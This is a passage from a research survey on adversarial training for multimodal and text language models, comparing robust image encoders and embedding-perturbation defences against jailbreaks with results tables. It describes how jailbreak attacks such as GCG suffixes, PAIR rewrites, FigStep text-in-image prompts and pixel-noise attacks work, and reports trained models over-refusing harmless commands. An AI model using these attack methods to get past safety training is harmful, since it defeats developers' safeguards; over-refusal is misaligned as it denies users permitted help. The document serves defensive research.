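Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that fitting an encoder into an existing LLaVA limits how robust it can become, because it has to keep CLIP's embeddings. They instead retrained LLaVA around each of several robust encoders.

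To choose the encoders, they learned a linear map from each one's output to CLIP's embedding space, then tested its zero-shot classification under attack. The encoders that stayed accurate in this quick test were also the ones that worked well in LLaVA. The best compromise was AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same architecture as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder and was adversarially pretrained on web images and captions. "Align" is LLaVA retrained with this encoder on clean photos. "Align+AT" adds adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255, with three PGD steps and a frozen image encoder.

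The table gives averages over two caption datasets and four question-answering datasets, all at 8/255. The single attack is one run of APGD. The ensemble uses several correct answers as targets, then attacks the surviving photos again at higher numerical precision.

| LLaVA's image encoder | Captions: clean | Single attack | Ensemble | Questions: clean | Single attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
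| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| Align | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Align+AT | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

Align scores higher than FARE on both clean and attacked photos, and this time both models have the same architecture and image size. Align+AT scores 4.3 points higher than Align on questions under the ensemble attack, but its clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower. The table also shows that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. At the same pixel budget, FARE's caption score is three times as high under the single attack as under the ensemble.

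The evidence for large-scale adversarial pretraining is strong, but the evidence against staying close to CLIP's embeddings is weaker. AdvXLCLIP-L differs from FARE in both ways, so its lead can't be attributed to either difference alone. The encoder trained only on ImageNet isn't kept close to CLIP's embeddings either, and it does worse than FARE, but it is also a smaller model. Training with FARE's loss on web-scale data would separate the two explanations, but Malik, Naseer and Khan don't report doing this. They also say that pretraining on images with captions matters more than scale alone, but they didn't test an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale images without captions.

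#### Adversarial training above a fragile encoder

Adversarial instruction tuning failed when LLaVA used its ordinary CLIP encoder. The average caption score on clean photos fell from 100.3 to 54.8, question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5 to 36.5, and both were zero under the ensemble attack. Wang and colleagues report that their own attempt with ordinary CLIP "results in a completely crashed model".

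A likely reason is how far an attack can move the image features. With ordinary CLIP, the features of clean and attacked photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 after LLaVA's connecting layers, an angle of about 58 degrees. With Align+AT, the similarity was about 0.95, or 18 degrees. If the features of an attacked dog photo no longer resemble those of a dog, the language model can't recover the right answer from them, and training it to do so only damages what it had already learned.

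The two teams disagree about whether to update the encoder at this stage. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that updating it lowered the caption score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues gained robustness when they updated it, but they used a twentieth of the usual learning rate, which may explain the difference.

### Compared with perturbing embeddings

| | VILLA | TeCoA and FARE | Web-scale adversarial pretraining |
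|---|---|---|---|
| Attack covered | Small shifts of image features or token embeddings; no published pixel attack | Pixel changes, with partial protection at 4/255 | Pixel changes, with much better protection at 4/255 and some at 8/255 |
| Clean VQA accuracy | Up by about 0.8 points | Down by 6 points (FARE) or 11 (TeCoA) in LLaVA, for encoders trained at 4/255 | Down by 0.7 points in ΔLLaVA |
| Compute | Twice UNITER-base's pretraining, plus about three times the usual fine-tuning | About 0.2 percent of CLIP's training | About a week on a TPU v4-512 pod for ΔCLIP |
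| Weights that change | The transformer and token embeddings, but not the detector | The image encoder only | The image encoder, then LLaVA's connecting layers and language model |

FARE trains only the image network, which Gan and colleagues leave frozen. It doesn't make the model more robust to changed words, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues for making the text encoder robust as well.

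Adversarial training on pixels does not always take more compute than training on embeddings. Each FARE update needs ten PGD steps through the image encoder, compared with VILLA's three through the transformer, but FARE needs far fewer updates. FARE's compute is small only relative to CLIP's original training, which used an enormous amount.

No published study seems to have trained the same vision-language model both ways and then attacked it by altering image pixels. The closest evidence is the failed attempt to train LLaVA above an ordinary CLIP encoder. Like VILLA, it froze the image encoder and trained the layers above it, but it used features from photos that an attacker had altered. Since that training gave no protection, VILLA's much smaller and less realistic shifts probably give none either, though the models differ too much to be sure. A direct test could train one copy of a LLaVA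 model with perturbed image features and another with a FARE encoder, then run the ensemble attack on both.

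## Does training on perturbed token embeddings protect against changed words?

Training on perturbed token embeddings gives language models some protection against changed words, and how much depends heavily on the size of the perturbations. For a news classifier, the usual small perturbations raised accuracy under a word-swapping attack from 19 percent to between 25 and 32 percent, and much larger ones raised it to about 52 percent. In chatbots, the method stops most attacks that append odd strings of tokens to a harmful request, but it sometimes fails when another model rewords the request.

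### When is an embedding adversary stronger?

An embedding adversary can reproduce a word change only if its perturbation radius is large enough to reach the replacement word's embedding. Zhu and colleagues keep FreeLB's radius small to preserve the sentence's meaning, so their claim that its adversary is "strictly stronger" than one that edits text may not hold.

Let $e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$. Replacing $v_i$ with $v'_i$ at each position $i$ in a set $S$ shifts those embeddings by $e_{v'_i} - e_{v_i}$ and leaves the rest alone. FreeLB's radius applies to the whole sentence, so it covers the change only if

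$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\|e_{v'_i}-e_{v_i}\|_2^2}\;\le\;\epsilon$$

Suppose, with invented distances, that "carrying" lies 0.8 from "holding" and "puppy" lies 0.6 from "dog". For the question "What is the dog holding?", a perturbation radius of 0.3 covers neither swap. A radius of 0.8 covers either one alone, but "What is the puppy carrying?" contains both, so covering it requires a radius of $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2} = 1$. If "chasing" lies 0.9 from "holding", that radius also covers "What is the dog chasing?", which may have a different answer, so training would teach the model to ignore a word that matters. A separate radius of 0.8 for each token covers both harmless swaps and excludes "chasing". But if a synonym lies farther from "holding" than "chasing", any radius that includes the synonym also includes "chasing".

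Some changes to a text can't be represented as perturbations of its token embeddings, because they change the number of tokens. A typo can split one token into three, and an attacker can add a whole sentence. The same text can also be split in different ways, for instance with "holding" as one token or as "hold" and "ing". *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that unusual splits can get language models to comply with harmful requests. Training on such splits cut the success rate of one attack on OLMo-2-7B from 40 to 2 percent. The training also protected against character noise, but only one version of it helped against added strings of tokens.

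A small radius may still be useful, because covering a swap is enough to protect against it but isn't required. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 1 on some sentence, and the margin falls by 2 for each unit that an embedding moves. A swap at distance 0.8 lowers the margin by 1.6, which fools the classifier. If training within a radius of 0.3 halves the slope, and the slope stays that low farther out, the same swap leaves a margin of 0.2 and the attack fails. Only experiments can show how far beyond the training radius the slope stays low.

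### Word swaps under common limits

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences for text classifiers. Earlier papers had used different rules for the attacker, so their results were hard to compare. The attacks in this benchmark find the words that matter most to the classifier's decision and replace them one by one with whichever candidate hurts the classifier most. TextFooler and TextBugger take candidates from a list of similar words, and BERT-Attack generates them with a language model.

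The attacker could try up to 50 replacements per word and had to keep the altered text close to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. On AG News, a dataset of short news items sorted by topic, it could change up to 30 percent of the words, or about 13 in an average item. On IMDB film reviews, which are much longer, the limit was 10 percent. The defender didn't know the attacker's list of synonyms.

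The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News, in percent. Data augmentation adds attacked texts to the training set. RanMASK averages the model's predictions over many randomly masked copies of a text.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
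| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |

With their usual small perturbations, PGD and FreeLB helped less against TextFooler than data augmentation, which trains on real attacked texts. But data augmentation requires knowing the attack in advance, and its advantage did not hold on IMDB, where accuracy under TextFooler was 19.0 percent with data augmentation, 26.0 with PGD, 29.4 with FreeLB and 10.3 with ordinary BERT.

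#### Why a larger search region helped

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the step that pulls the perturbation back within a set radius. Li, Xu and colleagues ran 30 ascent steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Since $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ can move the perturbation at most $t\alpha$, the number of steps now limits its size.

They also varied the radius directly, again on AG News:

| Radius | PGD: clean | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
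|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Limiting perturbations to a radius of 1 gave the same results as setting no limit, because the steps never reached that radius. Without an effective limit, FreeLB scored 45.8 under TextFooler. FreeLB++ scored 51.5, and the difference presumably comes from its extra steps.

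Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that a short search explores too little of the embedding space, so a strong attack lands outside the region the model has trained on. A longer search covers more of the space and provides more varied training examples, which would also help on clean text. But after too many steps, the perturbed examples no longer resemble the originals, and accuracy falls on both clean and attacked text. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD. Choosing the number of steps by clean accuracy therefore gives less protection than the method can provide.

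This explanation fits the idea that the region has to reach the replacement words, but nobody measured how far away those words were. It also doesn't explain why a larger radius didn't help FreeLB against BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack chooses words that fit the context, and these may lie farther from the original word than synonyms do.

Two other defences in the benchmark, DNE and ASCC, train on mixtures of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms, so the region they cover always includes the synonyms themselves. Under TextFooler, DNE kept 28.7 percent accuracy with its own synonym list and 44.9 percent with the attacker's. The same change raised ASCC's accuracy from 28.2 to 39.0 percent. The choice of synonyms clearly matters, but a defender can't normally know which words an attacker will use.

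Some of these scores may understate robustness, because word swaps often change a sentence's meaning and some "errors" may be correct answers to a different text. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites a study in which 56.5 percent of one method's attacks changed the meaning. Other scores may overstate robustness. A defence called SAFER rose from 31.8 to 78.6 percent under TextFooler just by letting its copies vote instead of averaging their scores. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which has no small changes in score to follow when the copies vote.

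In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training more broadly. They found that changing the input text, or augmenting the data before training, gave better robustness, while perturbing embeddings gave significantly better generalization. But as FreeLB++ shows, perturbing embeddings with a large enough search can beat data augmentation at robustness too.

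*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training these models against word swaps or embedding perturbations did not protect them well against attacks that inject content into a passage.

### Continuous adversarial training for chatbots

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The best-known automatic attack, GCG, appends a suffix of tokens to the request and uses gradients to replace those tokens repeatedly until a harmful answer becomes likely. R2D2, an earlier defence, ran GCG during training, which took about 2,570 passes through the model for every adversarial example.

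*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced GCG with ten gradient steps on the token embeddings, which take 20 passes through the model. By the paper's count, the whole training run needs about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y$ ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The search moves each token's embedding by at most $\epsilon$ to make $\hat y$ as likely as possible. With the resulting perturbation $\delta$, continuous adversarial training (CAT) minimises

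$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

up to weights on the terms. The first part makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The last part trains on ordinary conversations, without which the model might learn to refuse everything.

A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It trains the model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers by a fixed amount, relative to the original model's gap on the unperturbed request. The usual target is an increase of 2, which should multiply the odds of refusing by $e^2$, or about 7.

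#### Results against attacks made of real tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until it works. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded, before and after training. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

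| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65.0 → 0.0 | 90.0 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70.0 → 5.0 | 12.5 → 5.0 | 27.5 → 15.0 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5.0 | 10.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25.0 → 5.0 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25.0 → 0.0 | 12.5 → 0.0 | 40.0 → 0.0 | 8.14 → 7.53 |

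Protection against GCG carried over in every case, although training never used a suffix. The training perturbations didn't cover the attack. For Mistral, their radius was 5 percent of the average length of a token embedding, while two embeddings of that length at right angles are 1.4 lengths apart, or 28 times the radius. Perturbing existing tokens also doesn't add new ones, as a GCG suffix does. The model must have learned something that extends well beyond the perturbations used in training.

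The perturbations were necessary for this protection. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without them, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40. They did not try random perturbations of the same length, so it is unclear whether the perturbations had to be found by search. A long search was not needed on Gemma, where training with a single search step lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps.

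They also checked for masked gradients by removing the limit on the embedding attack's radius, and the attack then broke every model, as it should. Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with the loss under GCG ($r = 0.99$). They propose using embedding attacks as a stand-in for GCG because they take less compute, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on just four models.

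CAT protected least against PAIR. It barely helped Mistral and didn't help Phi-3-mini, perhaps because PAIR rewrites the whole request and so moves much farther from the training data than a suffix does. *MixAT* (2025) addresses this kind of gap by training on both real altered prompts and embedding perturbations, and found that training on either alone generalized less well. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the combination takes about as long to train as CAT.

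Some of the protection may come from recognising a style of request. The harmful training prompts are mostly commands, such as "Give instructions". In chats with their own models and R2D2's, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the models refused commands but answered the same requests when they were worded politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered only 65 percent of harmless commands such as "Tell me a story", down from 97.5 percent.

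### A theory of why it carries over

Fu and Wang (2026) give the first mathematical account in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a small model that learns from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a final $x$ whose $y$ the model has to predict. In each pair, $y_i$ is a linear function of $x_i$, and this function differs from prompt to prompt. A matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into an embedding, much as a lookup table does for tokens.

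In training, the adversary may move each example's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, it instead changes the inputs themselves, moving the last $M$ of them by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under this attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

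where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so training on perturbed embeddings limits the damage from perturbed inputs.

The bound is also lower if the singular values are similar. For example, if there are two singular values, both 1, the fraction without the factor for the attack's size is 2 for standard training and 1 for adversarial training at $\epsilon = 1$. If the singular values are 1 and 2, it is 17 for standard training and 8.5 for adversarial training.

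#### What the proof assumes

The model has a single layer of linear attention, which is much simpler than the attention in a real transformer, and it is trained on linear regression with Gaussian data. Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss and starts with several blocks of weights at zero. The embedding can't have more dimensions than the input, which is a mild condition, since real vocabularies are much larger than token embeddings. More importantly, the theory lets the attacker change inputs by any small amount, so it doesn't cover the discrete word changes that make text attacks different.

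The theorem also allows for a useless kind of robustness. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, many examples in the prompt and a single embedding weight $w$, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model reduces to

$$\text{prediction}\;=\;\text{correct answer}\times\frac{w^2}{w^2+\epsilon^2}$$

At $\epsilon = w$ the model predicts half the right value, and as $\epsilon$ grows its prediction approaches zero for every prompt. No attack can change the output of a model that always predicts zero, and its constant error fits within the $O(1)$ term. A chatbot that refuses everything is robust in the same sense. In the formula, a larger $w$ also cancels a larger $\epsilon$, a loophole that Miyato and colleagues closed by normalising their embeddings.

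*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites the theorem to justify perturbing a language model's internal vectors. The theorem makes the transfer plausible, but it doesn't predict how much protection a real model will get.

#### ER-CAT

The dependence on singular values led Fu and Wang to a new method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

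$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value of the model's embedding table. They tested it on six language models with six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. The table shows two of the attacks. The last column is the percentage of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, with a correction for length. Each cell gives the results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT.

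| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
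| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than CAT. This is clearest for Llama-2, where attacks succeed much less often and answer quality is almost the same. Vicuna gives far better answers with ER-CAT than with CAT, but the PAIR attack succeeds twice as often. Llama-3.1's answer quality drops by 16 points, with very little gain in safety.

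It is doubtful that the singular values are responsible. ER-CAT gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and this alone could make a model more useful and less safe. Fu and Wang were surprised that varying $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 made little difference, and they don't report a run with the lower weight but without the penalty. They also kept the radius at 0.05 in every experiment, so they didn't test the theorem's main prediction. Xhonneux and colleagues did vary the radius, but they associate a larger radius with more robustness and less usefulness in the main text of their paper, and with the opposite in the appendix.

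Whatever the explanation, CAT lowered answer quality for all six models, and for Mistral it did so drastically.

### Training CLIP on misspelled text

For vision-language models, the most direct evidence on changed text comes from a method that doesn't perturb embeddings. LEAF, which *Robustness in Both Domains* introduces, applies FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder. It trains the encoder $f_\theta$ to embed a misspelled caption $S'$ where the original encoder put the correct caption $S$:

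$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{S_i'}\;\big\|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\|_2^2$$

The maximum is over all captions that differ from $S_i$ by at most $k$ inserted, deleted or replaced characters, with $k = 1$ in training. To approximate it, LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that raises the loss most. LEAF excludes changes that create a new English word, such as changing "bear" to "beer".

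The table shows the accuracy of a large CLIP model with each combination of encoders. The image attack may change pixels by 2/255, and the text attack may change one character of a news item.

| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
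| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Each encoder protects only against attacks on its own input. The text encoder also helped CLIP find the right photo for a caption. When two characters in the caption were changed, CLIP ranked the right photo first 40.2 percent of the time instead of 30.7, and its accuracy on unchanged captions fell by less than half a percentage point.

Training on random misspellings instead of ones found by the search raised accuracy on attacked news text from 44.5 to 54.4 percent, over half of LEAF's gain. Removing the rule against new words raised robustness further, to 66.3 percent, but lowered clean ImageNet accuracy to 65.5 percent because the embeddings of different class names moved closer together. The "chasing" example has the same problem, because its training region also includes text with a different meaning.

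No one has compared LEAF with training on perturbed token embeddings on CLIP. LEAF also leaves out attacks that alter the image and text together, and it excludes word swaps because they often change the meaning.

### Why the case is stronger for text than for images

A changed word directly alters the input to the adversarially trained layers, while a changed pixel first passes through a frozen image network, which may magnify the change. A defender can calculate the distance between any two token embeddings and use it to choose the perturbation radius, but can only estimate how far an altered photo might move a region feature.

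Word attacks are also more constrained than pixel attacks, which can follow the gradient in almost any direction. An attacker swapping words has to choose from a limited number of embeddings, few of which are likely to lie in the most damaging direction. This may be why moderate smoothing already stops many word swaps.

These advantages apply mainly when one token replaces another. A reworded question can change every position, and on such questions VILLA's accuracy dropped as much as UNITER's. VILLA took tiny steps on VQA. The closest setting in the news benchmark is a radius of 0.01, at which PGD added less than 3 points under TextFooler and FreeLB added about 11, though the scale of the embeddings may differ. VILLA could probably protect better against word swaps with longer searches and a larger radius.

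## Do embedding perturbations make multimodal language models harder to jailbreak?

In published tests, embedding perturbations made multimodal models harder to jailbreak through either text or images. The main method, SafeMLLM, surrounds harmful requests with adversarial vectors and trains the model to refuse anyway. It lowered the success rate of one image-noise attack from 64 to 1.5 percent, averaged over six models. Perturbing only text embeddings during training, without any images, lowered it to 20 percent. It is less clear how often the trained models refuse harmless requests.

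### Why an image helps an attacker

Images, as well as text, can jailbreak a vision-language model, getting it to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The image encoder and projection layer turn the pixels into vectors that join the token embeddings in the language model's input sequence. Pixels can change in much smaller steps than words, so anyone with the model's weights can gradually adjust an image until a harmful answer becomes likely.

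Most research on attacking multimodal language models uses visual input. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) compared 65 studies in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, and 58 of them involve images or video.

The FigStep attack also uses images, but it prints the harmful question on a white picture and asks the model to answer it. The attack needs no gradients or noise, and it works when a model refuses a request in the text but not the same request in an image.

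### SafeMLLM: free vectors in place of an image

In LLaVA-13B an image takes up 576 positions in the sequence, ahead of the text. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, by Yin, Cao and colleagues, introduces SafeMLLM, which puts eight vectors there during training instead. No image produces these vectors. Another eight follow the request, where an attack such as GCG would append its suffix. One training iteration runs as follows:

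1. Draw four harmful requests $x_n$ from a set of 100. GPT-4 Turbo has written two replies to each, an opening that agrees to help, $c_n$ ("Sure, here is..."), and a refusal, $r_n$.
2. Start the front vectors $P^h$ and the back vectors $P^t$ as embeddings of random words. All four requests share them.
3. Keep the model's weights fixed and take 40 gradient steps on the vectors to make the agreeing replies likely.
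4. Keep the vectors fixed and update the model to make the refusals likely. Add an ordinary training loss, called the utility loss, on four harmless questions about images.

The search in step 3 minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_n \log p(c_n)\;-\;\lambda\sum_n\log\sigma\big(\log p(c_n)-\log p(r_n)\big)$$

where each probability is conditional on $P^h$, $x_n$ and $P^t$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Step 4 uses the same loss with $c_n$ and $r_n$ swapped.

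The second term depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two replies. Before weighting, the term is 0.13 when the agreeing reply is ahead by 2 and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Once the agreeing reply is far ahead, the gradient almost vanishes, so there is little benefit in making the refusal even less likely. Yin, Cao and colleagues chose this form because penalising the refusal directly can make a model produce meaningless text. Models trained without the first term often produced strings of word fragments, because both replies had become very unlikely.

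The update changes the projection layer and the language model through LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The image encoder stays frozen.

VILLA and CAT, the text-only method of Xhonneux and colleagues, add a small vector to each existing embedding. SafeMLLM instead inserts new vectors, and its paper gives no limit on how far they can move, so they can reach positions that no word embedding occupies, as an image's vectors can. But SafeMLLM's eight vectors can't reproduce an image's 576, and a search that starts from word embeddings may never get near the vectors that real images produce. The training therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an altered image, and its protection has to be tested with attacks.

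### Results on six models

Yin, Cao and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B versions of MiniGPT-v4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. They ran each gradient-based attack against the finished model, with full access to its weights. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether answers were harmful, and didn't count those that promised to help but contained nothing of substance. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. R2D2 and CAT train only the language model, which the team then reconnected to the image encoder.

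| Attack | What it changes | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Pixels, to get an agreeing reply | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| VAA | Pixels, to make toxic text likely | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GCG | A suffix of odd tokens | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text around the request | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | The request, printed in an image | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
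| MM-SafetyBench | A generated picture with harmful keywords | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

These figures are from a February 2025 preprint. The conference version appeared at CVPR in 2026.

ImgJP and VAA could change pixels without limit, so SafeMLLM withstood larger changes than the 4/255 or 8/255 usual in VQA tests. Adversarial training above an ordinary CLIP encoder, however, failed to protect LLaVA's answers about photos. This is probably because an attack on VQA destroys the evidence for the right answer, while a jailbreak by image noise leaves the harmful request unaltered in the text, where the model can refuse it without using the image.

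Training on examples of refusals, without any perturbation, gives a different kind of protection. VLGuard fine-tunes LLaVA on harmful images and questions paired with safe answers. On the two LLaVA models, it cut FigStep's success rate from 43 to 1 percent, but ImgJP's only from 67 to 62 percent. GCG's success rate against the 7B model rose from 62 to 79 percent. Examples seem to be enough to teach a model to recognise a request in a picture, but resisting optimised noise seems to require training on similar noise.

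### Is one kind of perturbation enough?

Training on perturbed text embeddings also makes attacks through the image less successful. CAT, which uses no images in training, cut ImgJP's average success by more than two thirds. This is probably because image vectors and token embeddings pass through the same layers, so a language model that still refuses when its text vectors are perturbed may also refuse when its image vectors are perturbed.

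The size of the effect varies widely, however. CAT lowered ImgJP's success rate from 67 to 6.5 percent on the two LLaVA models, but only from 65 to 50 percent on MiniGPT-v4-13B. It made MiniGPT-v4-7B slightly more vulnerable to FigStep, whose success rate rose from 22 to 28 percent, or three more of the 50 requests.

SafeMLLM's ablation is a cleaner test, because only the position of the vectors changes. It covers the 13B models under ImgJP:

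| Adversarial vectors in training | MiniGPT-v4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65 | 85 | 59 |
| After the request only | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| Before the request only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vectors in the image's position protect better against an attack through the image than vectors in the position of a text suffix, especially for InstructBLIP. But the suffix vectors alone lower the average attack success rate from 70 to 10 percent. Using both prevents only one more success per hundred requests on average than using the image-position vectors alone. Yin, Cao and colleagues did not run a text attack in this ablation, so it doesn't show whether the image-position vectors alone would stop GCG or AutoDAN.

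### Pixels, embeddings or hidden layers

In an appendix, Yin, Cao and colleagues compared SafeMLLM with training that perturbs pixels or hidden layers. One variant of SafeMLLM keeps the back vectors but replaces the front vectors with a real image and searches over its pixels.

Another variant adapts latent adversarial training (LAT), which Kumari and colleagues used in image classifiers before Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied it to text-only language models in 2024. The multimodal version perturbs the vectors of image and text tokens at the language model's input and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The image vectors at the input are the output of the projection layer, so perturbing them is the closest equivalent to VILLA's perturbation of region features.

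| Perturbed in training | Seconds per iteration, 7B / 13B | ImgJP success on LLaVA, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, and vectors after the request | 84.4 / 263.6 | 5 / 0 |
| Image and text vectors at five depths (LAT) | 55.7 / 192.4 | 10 / 3 |
| SafeMLLM's inserted vectors | 20.7 / 38.7 | 6 / 0 |

The success rates are too close to rank the methods, since each comes from only 100 requests, but SafeMLLM was four times as fast as the pixel version on the smaller model and almost seven times as fast on the larger one. The pixel search has to run the image encoder at every step, and both alternatives process 576 image tokens, while SafeMLLM processes only eight vectors. Training took about four hours per model on one A100 GPU. Using more vectors improved protection at first, but results got worse at 64, perhaps because the search had become harder.

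This comparison is good evidence that embedding perturbations can replace pixel perturbations as a defense against ImgJP. However, it covers only one attack and one family of models, and LAT might do better with settings chosen for it.

Training on perturbed pixels can also help, even without harmful requests in the training data. Malik, Naseer and Khan trained robust versions of LLaVA only to describe photos and answer questions under attack, and report substantially less toxic output when an altered image accompanies a harmful prompt. They also found that randomly transforming the image before it enters an ordinary model restored much of that model's accuracy under attack, apparently because the transformations disrupt the noise before it reaches the language model. That test assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the transformations, and one who does could search for noise that survives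 them.

### E$^2$AT: altered pixels and real suffixes

*E$^2$AT* (2025), whose method is called ProEAT in the March 2025 version, uses the more compute-intensive approach that SafeMLLM avoids. It perturbs pixels by up to 8/255 and appends a suffix of real tokens found with 20 steps of GCG. It adds no noise to token embeddings or hidden layers.

Projected image features come in through the loss. In the simplest version, a PGD search changes the pixels to move the projection layer's output as far as possible from its clean value, and training moves it back:

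$$\min_{F_p}\;\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\big\|F_p(z)-F_p(x)\big\|_2^2$$

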